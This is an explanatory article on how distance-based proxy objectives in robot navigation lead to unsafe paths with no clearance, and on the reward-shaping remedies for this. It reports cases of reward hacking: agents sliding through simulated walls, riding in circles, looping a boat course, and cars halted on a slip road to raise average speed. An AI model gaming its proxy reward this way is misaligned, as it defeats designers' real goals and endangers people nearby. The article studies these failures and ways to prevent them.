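# Proxy objectives in robot navigation: why minimising distance to the goal produces unsafe behaviour

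## What a robot is told when it is told to reach a goal

Robot navigation is the problem of moving a machine from one place to another without a person steering it. Delivery robots, warehouse vehicles, robot vacuum cleaners and automated cars all have to solve it. In most of them, software gives each possible movement a numerical score and picks the movement with the best one. The score usually measures length, time or progress toward the destination.

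People who share a space with a robot want it to do more than reach its goal. They also want it to keep a comfortable distance, avoid knocking over fragile things, and follow unwritten customs. *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots* (Kabir and Mysorewala, 2025) mentions keeping an appropriate distance and not driving between people who are talking. The *true objective* is what the designer and the people affected want, whether or not it is written down. The *proxy objective* is the measurable quantity that the designer gives the robot to optimise instead. Some proxy is unavoidable because a computer can only optimise a quantity it can calculate, but the harm comes from the difference between the proxy and the true objective.

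For example, suppose a round robot with a radius of 0.3 m must travel 10 m across an open floor. A pillar or, in another version, a person stands halfway along the straight line from start to goal. The *clearance* is the gap between the robot's edge and the nearest obstacle or person. If the robot's centre passes 0.5 m from the pillar's surface, the clearance is 0.2 m.

### One request, followed through the robot

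Many research and commercial robots run on ROS, the Robot Operating System, and navigate with Nav2, an open-source ROS package. In ROS's *NavigateToPose* message format, the caller starts a journey by supplying a pose (a position and a heading) and naming a behaviour tree, the script that sets when the robot plans, when it drives and what it does when stuck. On the way, the robot reports its current pose, the time elapsed, the estimated time remaining, the number of recovery manoeuvres and the distance remaining. The format in Nav2's *NavigateToPose Action* also includes the robot's sideways drift from its path and its error in heading. No field in the request or the progress report concerns clearance or people.

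Information about danger is supplied separately, through the map. Nav2's *Navigation Concepts* describes a *cost map*, a grid laid over the floor in which each cell holds a *cost*, a number that scores how bad it is to drive there. A planner looks for the route with the lowest total cost. A cell may be free, occupied or unknown, or it may have an "inflated" cost because an obstacle is near. Laser scanners, cameras and other sensors keep the grid up to date, and an engineer can draw in zones that the robot must never enter or must cross slowly.

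The robot also needs an estimate of its position on this map. Odometry tracks its movement from moment to moment using wheel sensors and similar instruments, but small errors accumulate, so a second program corrects the drift. Nav2 supplies one that keeps many guesses about the robot's position and favours those that best fit the sensor readings.

With a map and a position, the global planner can work out a route. The first use that Nav2's documentation lists for a planner is computing the shortest path. According to the documentation, a planner's criteria for a good path are "usually reduced compared to reality", so a further program, the smoother, may round off sharp turns and move the path away from obstacles. The local planner, which Nav2 calls the controller, then projects the robot's motion a short way ahead, checks what the robot can physically do, and sends a speed and a turning rate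 to the motors. It repeats this until the robot arrives.

In the 10 m example, the laser scanner detects something halfway, the robot marks the corresponding cells as occupied, and the global planner bends the route around them. A pillar and a person produce much the same occupied cells. Unless a developer has added a layer that recognises people and raises the cost near them, the robot will plan the same route past both.

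### The alternative: a policy trained by reward

A designer can also replace part of this chain with a *policy*, a rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. The robot learns the policy by trial and error, usually in simulation. After each action it receives a *reward*, a numerical score for what just happened, and training adjusts the policy to make the total reward as high as possible.

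In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018) trained a navigation policy at Google. Five times a second, the policy received 64 laser distance readings and the direction and distance of the goal, then set the robot's forward speed and turning rate. The researchers built the reward as designers usually do, by choosing *features*, which are measured properties of the robot's situation, and multiplying each by a *weight* that determines how much it counts. They used six features.

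| Feature, measured at each step | Weight |
|---|---|
| Constant 1 for every step taken | −0.446 |
| Straight-line distance to the goal, with a minus sign | 0.333 |
| Collision (1 if the robot hits something, otherwise 0) | −0.120 |
| Turning speed, with a minus sign | 0.153 |
| Distance to the closest obstacle | 0.671 |
| Arrival at the goal (1 or 0) | 16.081 |

At any one step, a metre of extra distance from obstacles counts for as much as two metres of approach to the goal. An automated search chose these weights, so they don't reflect a considered judgement about how bad a collision is. The search trained agents under many different weightings and kept the one whose agent reached the goal most reliably on a simulated floor of 23 by 18 m where nothing moved. Although the penalty for collisions is low, a collision may still have reduced the total reward substantially, because a robot stuck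 against a wall also loses the 16.081 for arriving. Chiang and colleagues use "true objective" in a much narrower sense, to mean arrival at the goal. They describe the task as reaching a position without collision, but the formula that scores it includes only arrival.

Time complicates the sum. Most training methods multiply each later reward by a *discount factor*, a number γ between 0 and 1, so that the total seen from the start is

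$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

At 0.5 m per second and five decisions per second, the 10 m trip takes 100 steps. If γ is 0.99, a bonus for arriving is worth only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its full value at the start of the trip. A reward that comes sooner is therefore worth more than an equal one that comes later.

### Four quantities called "distance to the goal"

Engineers use the phrase "reach a goal" loosely, for objectives based on different quantities. Suppose a robot's charging dock is 2 m away on the other side of a wall, and the drive through the nearest door is 9 m long. The *straight-line distance* is 2 m. The *path distance*, measured along the shortest route that avoids obstacles, is 9 m. The *travel time* at 0.5 m per second is 18 seconds plus the time spent turning. *Per-step progress* is the amount by which one of the two distances shrinks in one step. A move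 of 0.25 m toward the door shortens the path distance by 0.25 m but may lengthen the straight-line distance, in which case a reward for straight-line progress would penalise the robot for going the right way.

This is why Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, advised researchers to measure closeness to the goal by path distance. But *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that the shortest path is often not the fastest, because a robot with momentum loses time in tight turns, and the best route depends on which way it faces at the start.

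None of the four quantities measures anything about the people along the route. Designers choose them for practical reasons. Straight-line distance needs only two positions, which the robot's positioning system already supplies. Path distance needs a map, which a simulator always has. Designers have no comparable instrument for measuring whether a bystander feels crowded.

Distance also changes at nearly every step, and a learning robot depends on that. Arrival is what the designer wants, but a reward for arrival alone is *sparse*: an untrained robot that turns at random will almost never cross a building by luck, so it has nothing to learn from. A *progress reward* fills the gap by paying for each reduction in distance. Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, used a typical one:

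$$r_t = 10 \cdot \mathbf{1}_{\text{success}} - \Delta_t - 0.01$$

The first term gives a reward of 10 for stopping at the goal, Δ is the increase in path distance during the step, and the 0.01 is a small penalty for taking time. A forward move of 0.25 m straight toward the goal earns 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24. An unobstructed 10 m trip takes forty such moves and earns 9.6, plus the 10 for stopping at the goal. The formula has no term for contact or clearance.

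### How researchers score a run

The same preference for short routes appears in the score that researchers use to compare robots. Anderson and colleagues, a working group drawn from universities and company laboratories, wanted a single summary figure for simulated navigation and recommended *success weighted by path length*, or SPL. Each test run, or episode, gets a score of its own, and SPL is the average of those scores:

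$$\text{score of one episode} = S \times \frac{\ell}{\max(\ell, p)}$$

Here S is 1 if the robot stops close enough to the goal and declares that it has finished, and 0 otherwise, ℓ is the length of the shortest path, and p is the length of the path that the robot took. On the 10 m trip with the pillar removed, a robot that wanders and covers 12.5 m before stopping at the goal scores 1 × 10 / 12.5 = 0.8. If it stops too far from the goal, it scores 0, whatever path it took.

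Because SPL is averaged over episodes, a robot that fails half its episodes but drives the others perfectly scores 0.5, the same as a robot that always arrives by a route twice as long as necessary. Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020), in *ObjectNav Revisited*, listed other defects that specialists already knew about. A robot that stops just outside the success radius after 30 m of good driving scores 0, the same as one that never moved, and turning on the spot does not lower the score. They still kept SPL because they considered designing a better measure a separate job. It remains in general use. Monaci and colleagues report it, and *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) calls it a key metric.

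The formula does not account for how close the robot comes to people, which matters for safety. If a person again stands at the halfway mark, two very different runs can both succeed and both be 10.5 m long. In the first, the robot brushes the person's sleeve and then meanders a little near the goal. In the second, it swings wide around the person and then drives straight. S, ℓ and p are equal, so the scores are equal. Without the meandering, the first run would have scored higher than the second, because giving the person room adds length. Anderson and colleagues suggested counting contacts with obstacles, but as an auxiliary figure to report beside SPL. A benchmark can also end an episode at the first collision, which would penalise the touch but not a near miss.

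### Omissions, loopholes and plain errors

When a robot with a proxy objective does something harmful, the cause may be the objective or something else, and the remedy depends on which it is.

The simplest fault in an objective is leaving out something that matters. Harm to something the objective does not mention is called a *side effect*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) explains that a designer who specifies one task and ignores the rest of the environment has in effect declared indifference to everything else in it. *Parenting* (2019) gives a navigation example in a toy environment, where an agent must reach a goal with a movable box in its way. The box stands for a vase that a robot might break. The fastest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, and an agent rewarded only for speed will take that route. The brushed sleeve in the 10 m example is also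 a side effect.

*Reward hacking* means scoring highly on the proxy objective in a way that defeats its purpose. In one well-documented case, simulated robots in Habitat, a simulator of building interiors, slid along walls they drove into instead of stopping. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) found that trained agents exploited this to follow efficient paths that appeared to run through walls. The loophole was in the simulator's physics, but a score based on distance rewarded agents for using it. The researchers added a way to switch sliding off, but according to Monaci and colleagues, sliding was still on by default in 2025. They found that one kind of agent trained with sliding succeeded in 83.6% of episodes when tested with sliding and 54.6% when tested without it. Many of the failures without sliding came from getting stuck far from the goal.

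The two categories overlap in some cases, since a robot that slides along a wall may also damage it. The useful distinction is whether the robot did the job. Pushing the box is a real way to reach the goal, although it causes harm that nobody included in the objective, while sliding through a wall would be impossible in a real building.

Other failures can occur even when the objective is not at fault. Chiang and colleagues tested their policy on a physical robot in an office, with a person playing with a dog nearby. The robot stopped for obstacles and avoided them reliably. The only failures they observed involved things the laser scanner could not detect, such as human feet, which were below its field of view. Their reward included both collision and distance from obstacles, but giving either more weight would not have helped, because the robot had no measurement of the obstacles it could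 not detect.

A bruised foot in the 10 m example could therefore have several causes, and the robot's records can help to tell them apart. If the cost map contained the person and the planned route still grazed her, the costs were wrong. If the map's cells were empty where she stood, the sensor or the software that fills the map was at fault. If the planned route left her enough room but the robot strayed from it, the position estimate or the controller failed.

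## Why the shortest route runs as close to danger as it is allowed

A planner that minimises only path length will steer a robot along the edge of any obstacle in its way. This follows from the geometry of shortest paths, so it happens even when the map is accurate and the software has no bugs.

A round robot with a radius of 0.3 m touches an obstacle when its centre is 0.3 m from the obstacle's surface, so planning a path for the robot is the same as planning one for its centre among obstacles grown by 0.3 m on every side. If a path bends on open floor, a short straight line across the inside of the bend also stays on open floor and is shorter than the piece it replaces, so the original path was not the shortest. A shortest path can therefore bend only where it touches a grown obstacle and is straight everywhere else, like a string pulled tight around furniture. Wherever the path touches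 a grown obstacle, the robot's edge touches the real one and the clearance is zero.

Among obstacles with flat sides, a shortest path turns only at corners. In 1979 Tomás Lozano-Pérez and Michael Wesley built a planning method on this fact. Their method joins every pair of corners that have an unobstructed line between them, adds the start and the goal, and searches the resulting network, known as a visibility graph, for the shortest path from start to goal. A planner that searches a grid tends to cut corners just as closely, to within about the width of a cell, unless it penalises cells beside a wall more than cells in the middle of the room.

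Setting a minimum distance from obstacles moves the shortest path outward, but the path still runs as close as the rule allows. If an engineer forbids the robot to come within 0.2 m of anything, a pillar in effect grows by 0.2 m on every side, and the shortest path around it passes exactly 0.2 m from its real surface.

Turning close to the inside of a corner also gives a robot less warning of what is around it. For example, two corridors, each 2 m wide, meet at a right angle, and a person is standing in the middle of the second, 1 m past the corner. A robot whose centre is 0.3 m from the inner wall can't see her until it is 0.3 m short of the corner, whereas from the middle of the corridor it could see her from 1 m short.

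### What half a metre costs

The 10 m trip with a pillar at the halfway mark puts numbers on this. Give the pillar a radius of 0.5 m. Let R be the distance that the robot's centre keeps from the centre of the pillar, and let d be the 5 m between the start and that same point. The shortest path runs straight until it touches the circle of radius R, follows the circle for a short arc, and then runs straight to the goal. Its length is

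$$L(R) = 2\sqrt{d^2 - R^2} + 2R\arcsin(R/d)$$

With no clearance, R is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 m and the path is 10.13 m long. Half a metre of clearance increases R to 1.3 m and the path to 10.34 m, which is 2% longer. At 0.5 m per second, the robot takes less than half a second longer to travel it.

A real robot also strays from its planned path because its position estimate and steering are imperfect. Suppose the sideways error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, so about two thirds of errors are smaller than 0.1 m. On a path with no clearance, any error toward the pillar causes contact, and half of all errors are in that direction.

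| Planned clearance | Path length | Extra length | Chance of contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 10.13 m | none | 50% |
| 0.1 m | 10.16 m | 3 cm | 16% |
| 0.2 m | 10.20 m | 7 cm | 2% |
| 0.5 m | 10.34 m | 21 cm | under one in a million |

The last column is simplified because it is calculated from a single error at the closest point, whereas an error that fluctuates while the robot rounds the pillar gives the robot several chances to touch it. Very large errors, such as those from a slipping wheel, are also usually more common than a normal distribution implies, so the bottom figure is too optimistic. However, a controller that monitors the laser scanner may stop or swerve before contact. The comparison between rows still holds, and an extra 7 cm of driving removes most of the risk.

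Extra clearance also adds the least length when the path is closest to the pillar. Moving the path outward by 1 cm adds about 3 mm to a path that touches the pillar, and about 7 mm to one that already clears it by a metre.

A planner that minimises length still returns the path in the first row, because that path is shorter than the last (10.13 against 10.34) and the objective does not reward clearance. Success weighted by path length is 1 for the first path and 0.98 for the last.

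### When an objective leaves something out

The pillar is one instance of a general problem that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the state of the world with L numbers, one for each attribute that a person cares about. The person's utility U, a score for how good the state is, rises with every attribute. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states s are physically possible. C also rises with every attribute, so having more of one leaves less room for the others. Each attribute has a lower bound. The designer gives the robot a proxy objective that includes only J of the L attributes, and the robot changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

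The pillar example has two attributes, the shortness of the path and its clearance. The constraint is the table above, which gives the minimum path length for each clearance. Clearance cannot go below zero, and the proxy measures only shortness.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lower bound. If an unmentioned attribute ended above its lower bound, lowering it slightly would free room under the constraint, because C rises with every attribute. The robot could use that room to raise an attribute that the proxy does mention. The new state would be possible and have a higher proxy score, so the process would not have finished. On the way around the pillar, a path with 10 cm of clearance to spare can always become 3 cm shorter by giving up those 10 cm.

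Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and note that the final state may not even be bad. Their second theorem gives the condition under which it must be bad. For every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be *compact*, which here means that it includes its own edges and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, any sufficiently large change to the world is then either impossible or undesirable. If the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility down to u or below, however low u is, provided that an attribute the proxy omits has a low enough lower bound. If the condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy can rise as far as possible without guaranteeing such a loss.

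The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by how much of the constraint that increase uses up. When sensitivity shrinks toward zero as an attribute grows (and some technical conditions hold), the first trades between attributes may be worthwhile but later ones are not. In their example, a system that recommends online content optimises two of four attributes. Whichever two the designer picks, overall utility rises at first, levels off and then falls.

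### Where the model fits navigation

The first theorem describes the pillar case almost exactly. The second fits less well, because it depends on an attribute that can fall without limit, and clearance can't fall below zero. The harm done at zero clearance depends on what the robot is passing. A slow delivery robot that touches a concrete pillar causes a scratch at worst. The geometry is the same when an automated car passes a cyclist at 50 km/h, but contact would do far more harm.

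The assumption that every attribute competes with every other needs the most care. Clearance competes with length when the pillar stands on the direct line. If the pillar's centre is 2 m to the side, the straight path passes it with 1.2 m to spare. Giving up that clearance would not shorten the trip, so the planner keeps it, even though the objective still omits clearance. A shorter route also usually reduces some other things the objective omits, such as battery use and the time the robot spends blocking a corridor.

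A designer can therefore ask of each omitted concern whether ignoring it would shorten the route. Ignoring motor noise or the colour of the warning light would not, but a robot can save distance by cutting close to corners, crossing a newly planted flower bed, or passing between two people in conversation. The planner will choose these manoeuvres whenever they are part of the shortest path.

A length-minimising planner may neglect a concern left out of its objective even when respecting it would not lengthen the path. Suppose the paths to the left and right of the pillar are equally long, and a child is sitting on the floor to the left. The planner scores both paths equally, so its choice may depend on the order in which the program examines the grid cells.

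Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the robot holds every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. They acknowledge that this is hard to arrange because the list of attributes to leave alone is long and mostly unknown. Alternatively, a person can keep revising the proxy, each time naming the attributes that matter most in the current state. This works only over short stretches, and only if the robot never reduces an unmentioned attribute without gaining something in return. Without that assumption, the best worst-case strategy is to switch the robot off immediately.

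### Mentioning every concern may not be enough

A natural response is to add the missing attribute to the objective. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that include everything people care about but trade the attributes against each other at the wrong rates. It cites Neth (2026), who argued that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model considers only limited kinds of proxy, and that proxies sensitive to every attribute are also worth studying.

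Their result concerns the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which no attribute can improve unless another gets worse. If the possible states are bounded, then for any state on the frontier, some proxy increases with every attribute and is maximised at that state. So even a robot whose objective includes every attribute could end up in the worst state on the frontier.

The path that touches the pillar is on the frontier because no other path is as short. Suppose a designer rewards clearance, with each metre of it offsetting 0.3 m of length. Moving away from the pillar adds at least 0.32 m of length per metre of clearance, so the best path still touches the pillar even though the objective rewards clearance. If each metre of clearance offsets 0.5 m instead, the best path clears the pillar by 0.44 m.

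Cross and colleagues also considered proxies that are correct about nearly every outcome. In their example, a program controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People value the four possible outcomes at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, when both trains turn and collide, 0. If a proxy assigns the correct values to the first three but gives the collision 1.0, a program that optimises it will cause the collision. In a finite world where people regard no outcome as perfect, one wrongly valued state is enough to produce this kind of failure.

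These proofs show that harmful proxies exist, but not how often a designer or a training process would produce one, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge. An engineer is unlikely to give a collision the top score by accident. Setting the weight on clearance slightly too low is a much more common mistake.

### Whether better optimisation makes things worse

Early optimisation does not harm the true objective. A robot that initially wanders might cover 12.5 m on the way to its goal. Shortening that route to 10.34 m removes unnecessary detours and can still leave half a metre of clearance around the pillar. Only the last 21 cm of shortening, about 9% of the total, uses up that clearance.

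This rise and fall is the pattern of *Goodhart's law*, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) investigated how common the pattern is. They generated many small environments, including grids to cross and a cliff edge to avoid. In each, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random and blended them into ten proxies, each further from the true reward than the last. They then optimised the proxies with increasing thoroughness and tracked the true reward, which rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

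That percentage comes from randomly drawn rewards in toy problems, so it doesn't estimate how often a real delivery robot would go wrong. Karwowski and colleagues' explanation is more widely useful. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. All achievable policies then form a solid shape with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in that space. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction from inside the shape improves both. Eventually the policy reaches a face and can only move along it, and the direction that still raises the proxy may lower the true reward. The pillar has a similar effect on the wandering robot, because it makes any further shortening of the route reduce clearance.

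Karwowski and colleagues used this picture to decide when to stop training. Let θ be the largest angle the designer thinks could separate the proxy from the true reward. Training should stop when the gain in the proxy, per unit of change in behaviour, falls below sin θ times the strength of the proxy reward, because beyond that point some true reward consistent with θ would start to fall. In their tests, the rule prevented every decline, but it also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it stops for the worst true reward that θ permits, and the actual one is usually more favourable. If the designer's guess for θ is too small, the true reward can still fall.

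The problem appears more abruptly in learning systems. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies in four simulated settings with nine deliberately flawed proxies. The setting closest to navigation was a motorway with a slip road. Most of the cars had simulated human drivers, and the policy controlled the acceleration of a few automated cars based on the positions and speeds of the cars around them. The true objective was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed.

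The two treat a car that never joins the motorway differently, although they sound equivalent. Suppose ten cars travel at 20 m per second and one waits to merge. If merging slows all eleven to 18, the average speed is 18. If the eleventh car stays on the slip road, the average is 200/11, or 18.2. The second outcome scores higher on the proxy, although one passenger never arrives.

Pan and colleagues varied the size of the policy network. Small networks learned to merge and slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the automated cars on the slip road, which raised the proxy score but made commutes much longer. This change was sudden, so it was hard to predict from the smaller networks' results. For five of the nine proxies, the true score fell as the networks grew. The shift was sudden for four of those five, three of them in the traffic setting.

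The precision of the policy's actions mattered as well as network size. When the traffic policy could choose its acceleration more finely, the proxy score stayed roughly the same and the true score fell. An ordinary planner can show a similar effect for a simpler reason. On a coarse grid, a cell counts as occupied if the pillar covers any part of it, which leaves an accidental margin that a finer grid removes.

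The other four proxies caused no such decline. In one video game, larger networks trained on a flawed proxy also did better at the real task. A more powerful optimiser is therefore dangerous only when the proxy diverges from the true objective somewhere the optimiser can reach. The damage in the pillar example is also limited, because once a planner has found the shortest path, more computing power cannot shorten it. A learned policy, however, usually scores far below the best possible, so further training can produce behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

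Pan and colleagues also tested whether software could detect a bad policy by comparing its actions with those of a trusted one. On the merging task with the speed proxy, their three detectors scored 53%, 55% and 71% on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

Designers choose average speed or path length as a proxy because it matches their real goal for the behaviour they have in mind. Faster traffic means shorter commutes when people drive normally. The shorter of two routes that ordinary pedestrians take is usually better, since few people brush against strangers to save 20 cm.

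Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) formalise this observation in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from a *base policy* that represents ordinary behaviour. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy. The definition allows the proxy to be very wrong in situations the base policy rarely reaches, and strong optimisation may lead a policy into those situations.

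The remedy is to penalise the new policy for spending time in unfamiliar situations. Let G be a policy's gain over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the reward under ordinary behaviour, and let D measure how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions departs from the old one. D is a standard statistical quantity, the χ² divergence, which grows quickly when the new policy often visits places that the base policy seldom did. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

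$$G_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,D}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a D of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If D is 4 for the same proxy gain, the bound drops to −0.25 and no longer guarantees any improvement.

They tested the penalty on several problems, including Pan and colleagues' merging task, where the base policy was a model of human driving. The true reward was the negative of total commute time, in thousands. The base policy scored −2.28. Training on the proxy, average speed, without the penalty gave −57.38, about 25 times as bad. Adding the penalty gave −1.15, which is roughly half the base policy's commute time and close to the −0.93 from training on the true reward. These are medians over five training runs, at the best of several penalty strengths. Picking the best strength required knowing the true reward, which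 a designer in the field would not have.

The form of the penalty matters too. A common alternative compares only the actions that two policies choose in the same situation, and in two of the five settings it failed to improve on the base policy. Small differences in action can add up. A robot that steers 3 degrees to one side acts almost as before at every moment, but after 5 m it is 26 cm off its old path, which is enough to turn a comfortable pass into a collision. The penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend would reflect the change in position as well as the change in steering angle.

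In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) trained policies against the worst true reward compatible with a given correlation. They report better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in all the environments they tried. In one version, the worst-case reward is a weighted sum of known features, so a designer can see which omitted or underweighted feature would do the most damage. The designer still has to supply the correlation, and a low value produces a more cautious policy.

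Both methods depend on a base policy that already behaves acceptably and covers the situations that matter. A delivery company could use recordings of people steering its robots by remote control. If none of them ever squeezed past a pushchair on a narrow pavement, the recordings do not show how bad that would be, and the guarantees apply only to policies that also never do it.

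## What learning robots do when rewarded for getting closer

Designers usually guide a learning robot with a reward based on distance to the goal. They can do this in at least three ways. They can penalise the robot at every step for its distance from the goal, reward it for every step that brings it closer, or reward it for approaching and penalise it equally for retreating. These similar-sounding methods produce very different behaviour, even with nobody on the floor.

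### Charging for distance at every step

Suppose the reward at each step is minus the robot's straight-line distance to the goal. This works well on open floor, because driving straight to the goal leaves the fewest steps spent far from it, but a wall can change the result.

Put the robot 1 m from its goal with a long wall in between. The end of the wall is about 12 m away, so the way round is 24 m. The robot covers it in 20 steps of 1.2 m, and its straight-line distance to the goal averages about 6 m on the way. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting at the wall forever costs

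$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99} = 100$$

The detour costs about 6 at each of the 20 steps and nothing after that:

$$6 \times \frac{1 - 0.99^{20}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 109$$

The robot does better by waiting. More training won't move it, because waiting is the best policy under this reward.

Whether waiting scores better than the detour depends on the starting distance, the discount factor and any arrival bonus. A robot that starts 2 m from the goal should take the same detour, because waiting would bring a total penalty of 200. A discount factor of 0.995, which gives later penalties more weight, also favours the detour. From 1 m, the penalty is then 200 for waiting and about 114 for the detour. With the original distance and discount factor, an arrival bonus of 12 would be enough, because it is worth 9.8 at the start of the detour and the detour's penalty is about 9 larger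 than that of waiting. The reward that Chiang and colleagues used also penalises straight-line distance, but its deduction for every step and its large arrival bonus make waiting less attractive.

Measuring distance along the path to the goal removes the robot's incentive to stay at the wall. By this measure, the robot at the wall is 24 m from its goal, so waiting there incurs a penalty of 24 per step, and every step of the detour reduces that penalty.

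Distance can also mislead the training process even when reaching the goal earns the best score. In a maze experiment published in 2011, researchers evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot. They tested many networks, kept the best, altered them at random and repeated the process. A network's score depended only on how close the robot was to the goal at the end of its run. But the mazes had dead ends close to the goal. A robot that stopped in one of them outscored a robot that had completed half of the real route, so the process tended to discard networks that were learning the real route.

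The researchers compared this with *novelty search*, which ignores the goal and favours robots that end up where no earlier robot has. They also selected networks at random as a control.

| How the researchers selected networks | Medium maze: runs that found a solution | Hard maze: runs that found a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
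| At random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than selecting at random. Even on the medium maze, it took about 56,000 trials on average, compared with 18,000 when novelty was rewarded. Novelty search suits a closed maze because a robot can end up in only so many different places, and one of them is the goal. In an open city, a robot trained the same way could wander for a very long time. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that straight-line distance is a poor guide than that novelty is a good replacement.

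### Paying only for steps that get closer

Suppose a robot's reward for each step is the amount by which it gets closer to the goal, or zero if it gets no closer. Moving away isn't penalised, so the robot can earn the same reward repeatedly by backing away and returning.

If each step is 0.25 m, a step back earns 0 and the step forward that follows earns 0.25. With a discount factor of 0.99, repeating this forever is worth

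$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.25}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 12.4$$

A robot one step from the goal could finish instead of shuttling and earn 0.25 plus any arrival bonus. With a bonus of 10, finishing is worth 10.25, and shuttling still earns more. A bonus of 13 would make the robot finish. Without discounting, the total reward from shuttling grows without limit, so no bonus is large enough.

In the classic case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), the agent earned reward for moving closer to the goal rather than for arriving, and it learned to ride in circles. It was not penalised for riding away, so it could collect the reward for approaching each time round. The same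 paper describes a boat-racing game from 2016 in which the designers rewarded the agent for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled, hitting the same few targets, and never completed a lap.

Designers of robots for crowded places have also had to stop them from oscillating around the goal to collect points. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Mapless Crowd Navigation with Perceived Risk*, Anas, Ong and Malik (2023) gave their robot 1 point for any step that brought it closer to the goal and 1 point for any step that turned it more directly toward the goal. They deducted 2 points at every step to prevent the oscillation.

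The deduction works because it equals the maximum reward for a step. A step that both approaches the goal and improves the heading now scores 0, a step that does only one of these scores −1, and a step that does neither scores −2. Approaching still scores better than retreating, which guides the robot, but it can no longer gain points by going back and forth. Any positive reward has to come from elsewhere, and Anas and colleagues gave 200 points for reaching the goal and 200 for reaching each of a series of waypoints on the way.

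In simulation, their robot reached its goal in every test, with 20 obstacles moving in four different patterns. The results are averaged over ten runs per pattern. The robot was slow, with a top speed of 0.22 m per second, and the obstacles moved at a fifth of that. The deduction also matters for safety, because it makes the robot lose more reward for every second it waits for someone to pass.

### Paying for approach and charging for retreat

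Another fix is to penalise the robot for moving away by the same amount it is rewarded for moving closer. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that adding a reward of this kind, in the right form, leaves the best policy unchanged. They traced some well-known failures of progress rewards to rewards that lacked this form.

The designer starts by giving every situation s a number Φ(s), known as its *potential*. In navigation, a natural choice is minus the distance to the goal, so the potential rises as the robot gets closer and is 0 at the goal. When the robot moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

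$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. Adding up this extra reward over a whole journey, with the usual discounting, gives

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] + \dots$$

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁), and the second takes it away again. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) between the second bracket and the third, and so on along the route. After N steps, all that is left is

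$$\gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the journey goes on long enough, the first term shrinks to zero and the total becomes −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. Every policy gets the same extra reward, so the policy that was best without it is still best.

For example, a robot starts 2 m from its goal and moves 1 m per step, with a discount factor of 0.99.

| Behaviour | Extra reward at each step | Discounted total |
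|---|---|---|
| Drives straight to the goal | 1.01, 1.00 | 2 |
| Backs away 1 m, then drives to the goal | −0.97, 1.02, 1.01, 1.00 | 2 |
| Stands still forever | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, … | 2 |

Even a robot that never moves eventually collects the full 2 points. The extra reward therefore gives the robot no incentive to reach the goal, so the designer still has to supply one, such as an arrival bonus.

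Potential-based shaping can still speed up learning because it gives immediate feedback. Many learning methods estimate the total reward that will follow each action and correct that estimate with experience. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several such methods, adding the extra reward leads to the same corrections as leaving it out and building the potential into the initial estimates. The potential therefore serves as an initial guess about which places are promising, which experience can correct.

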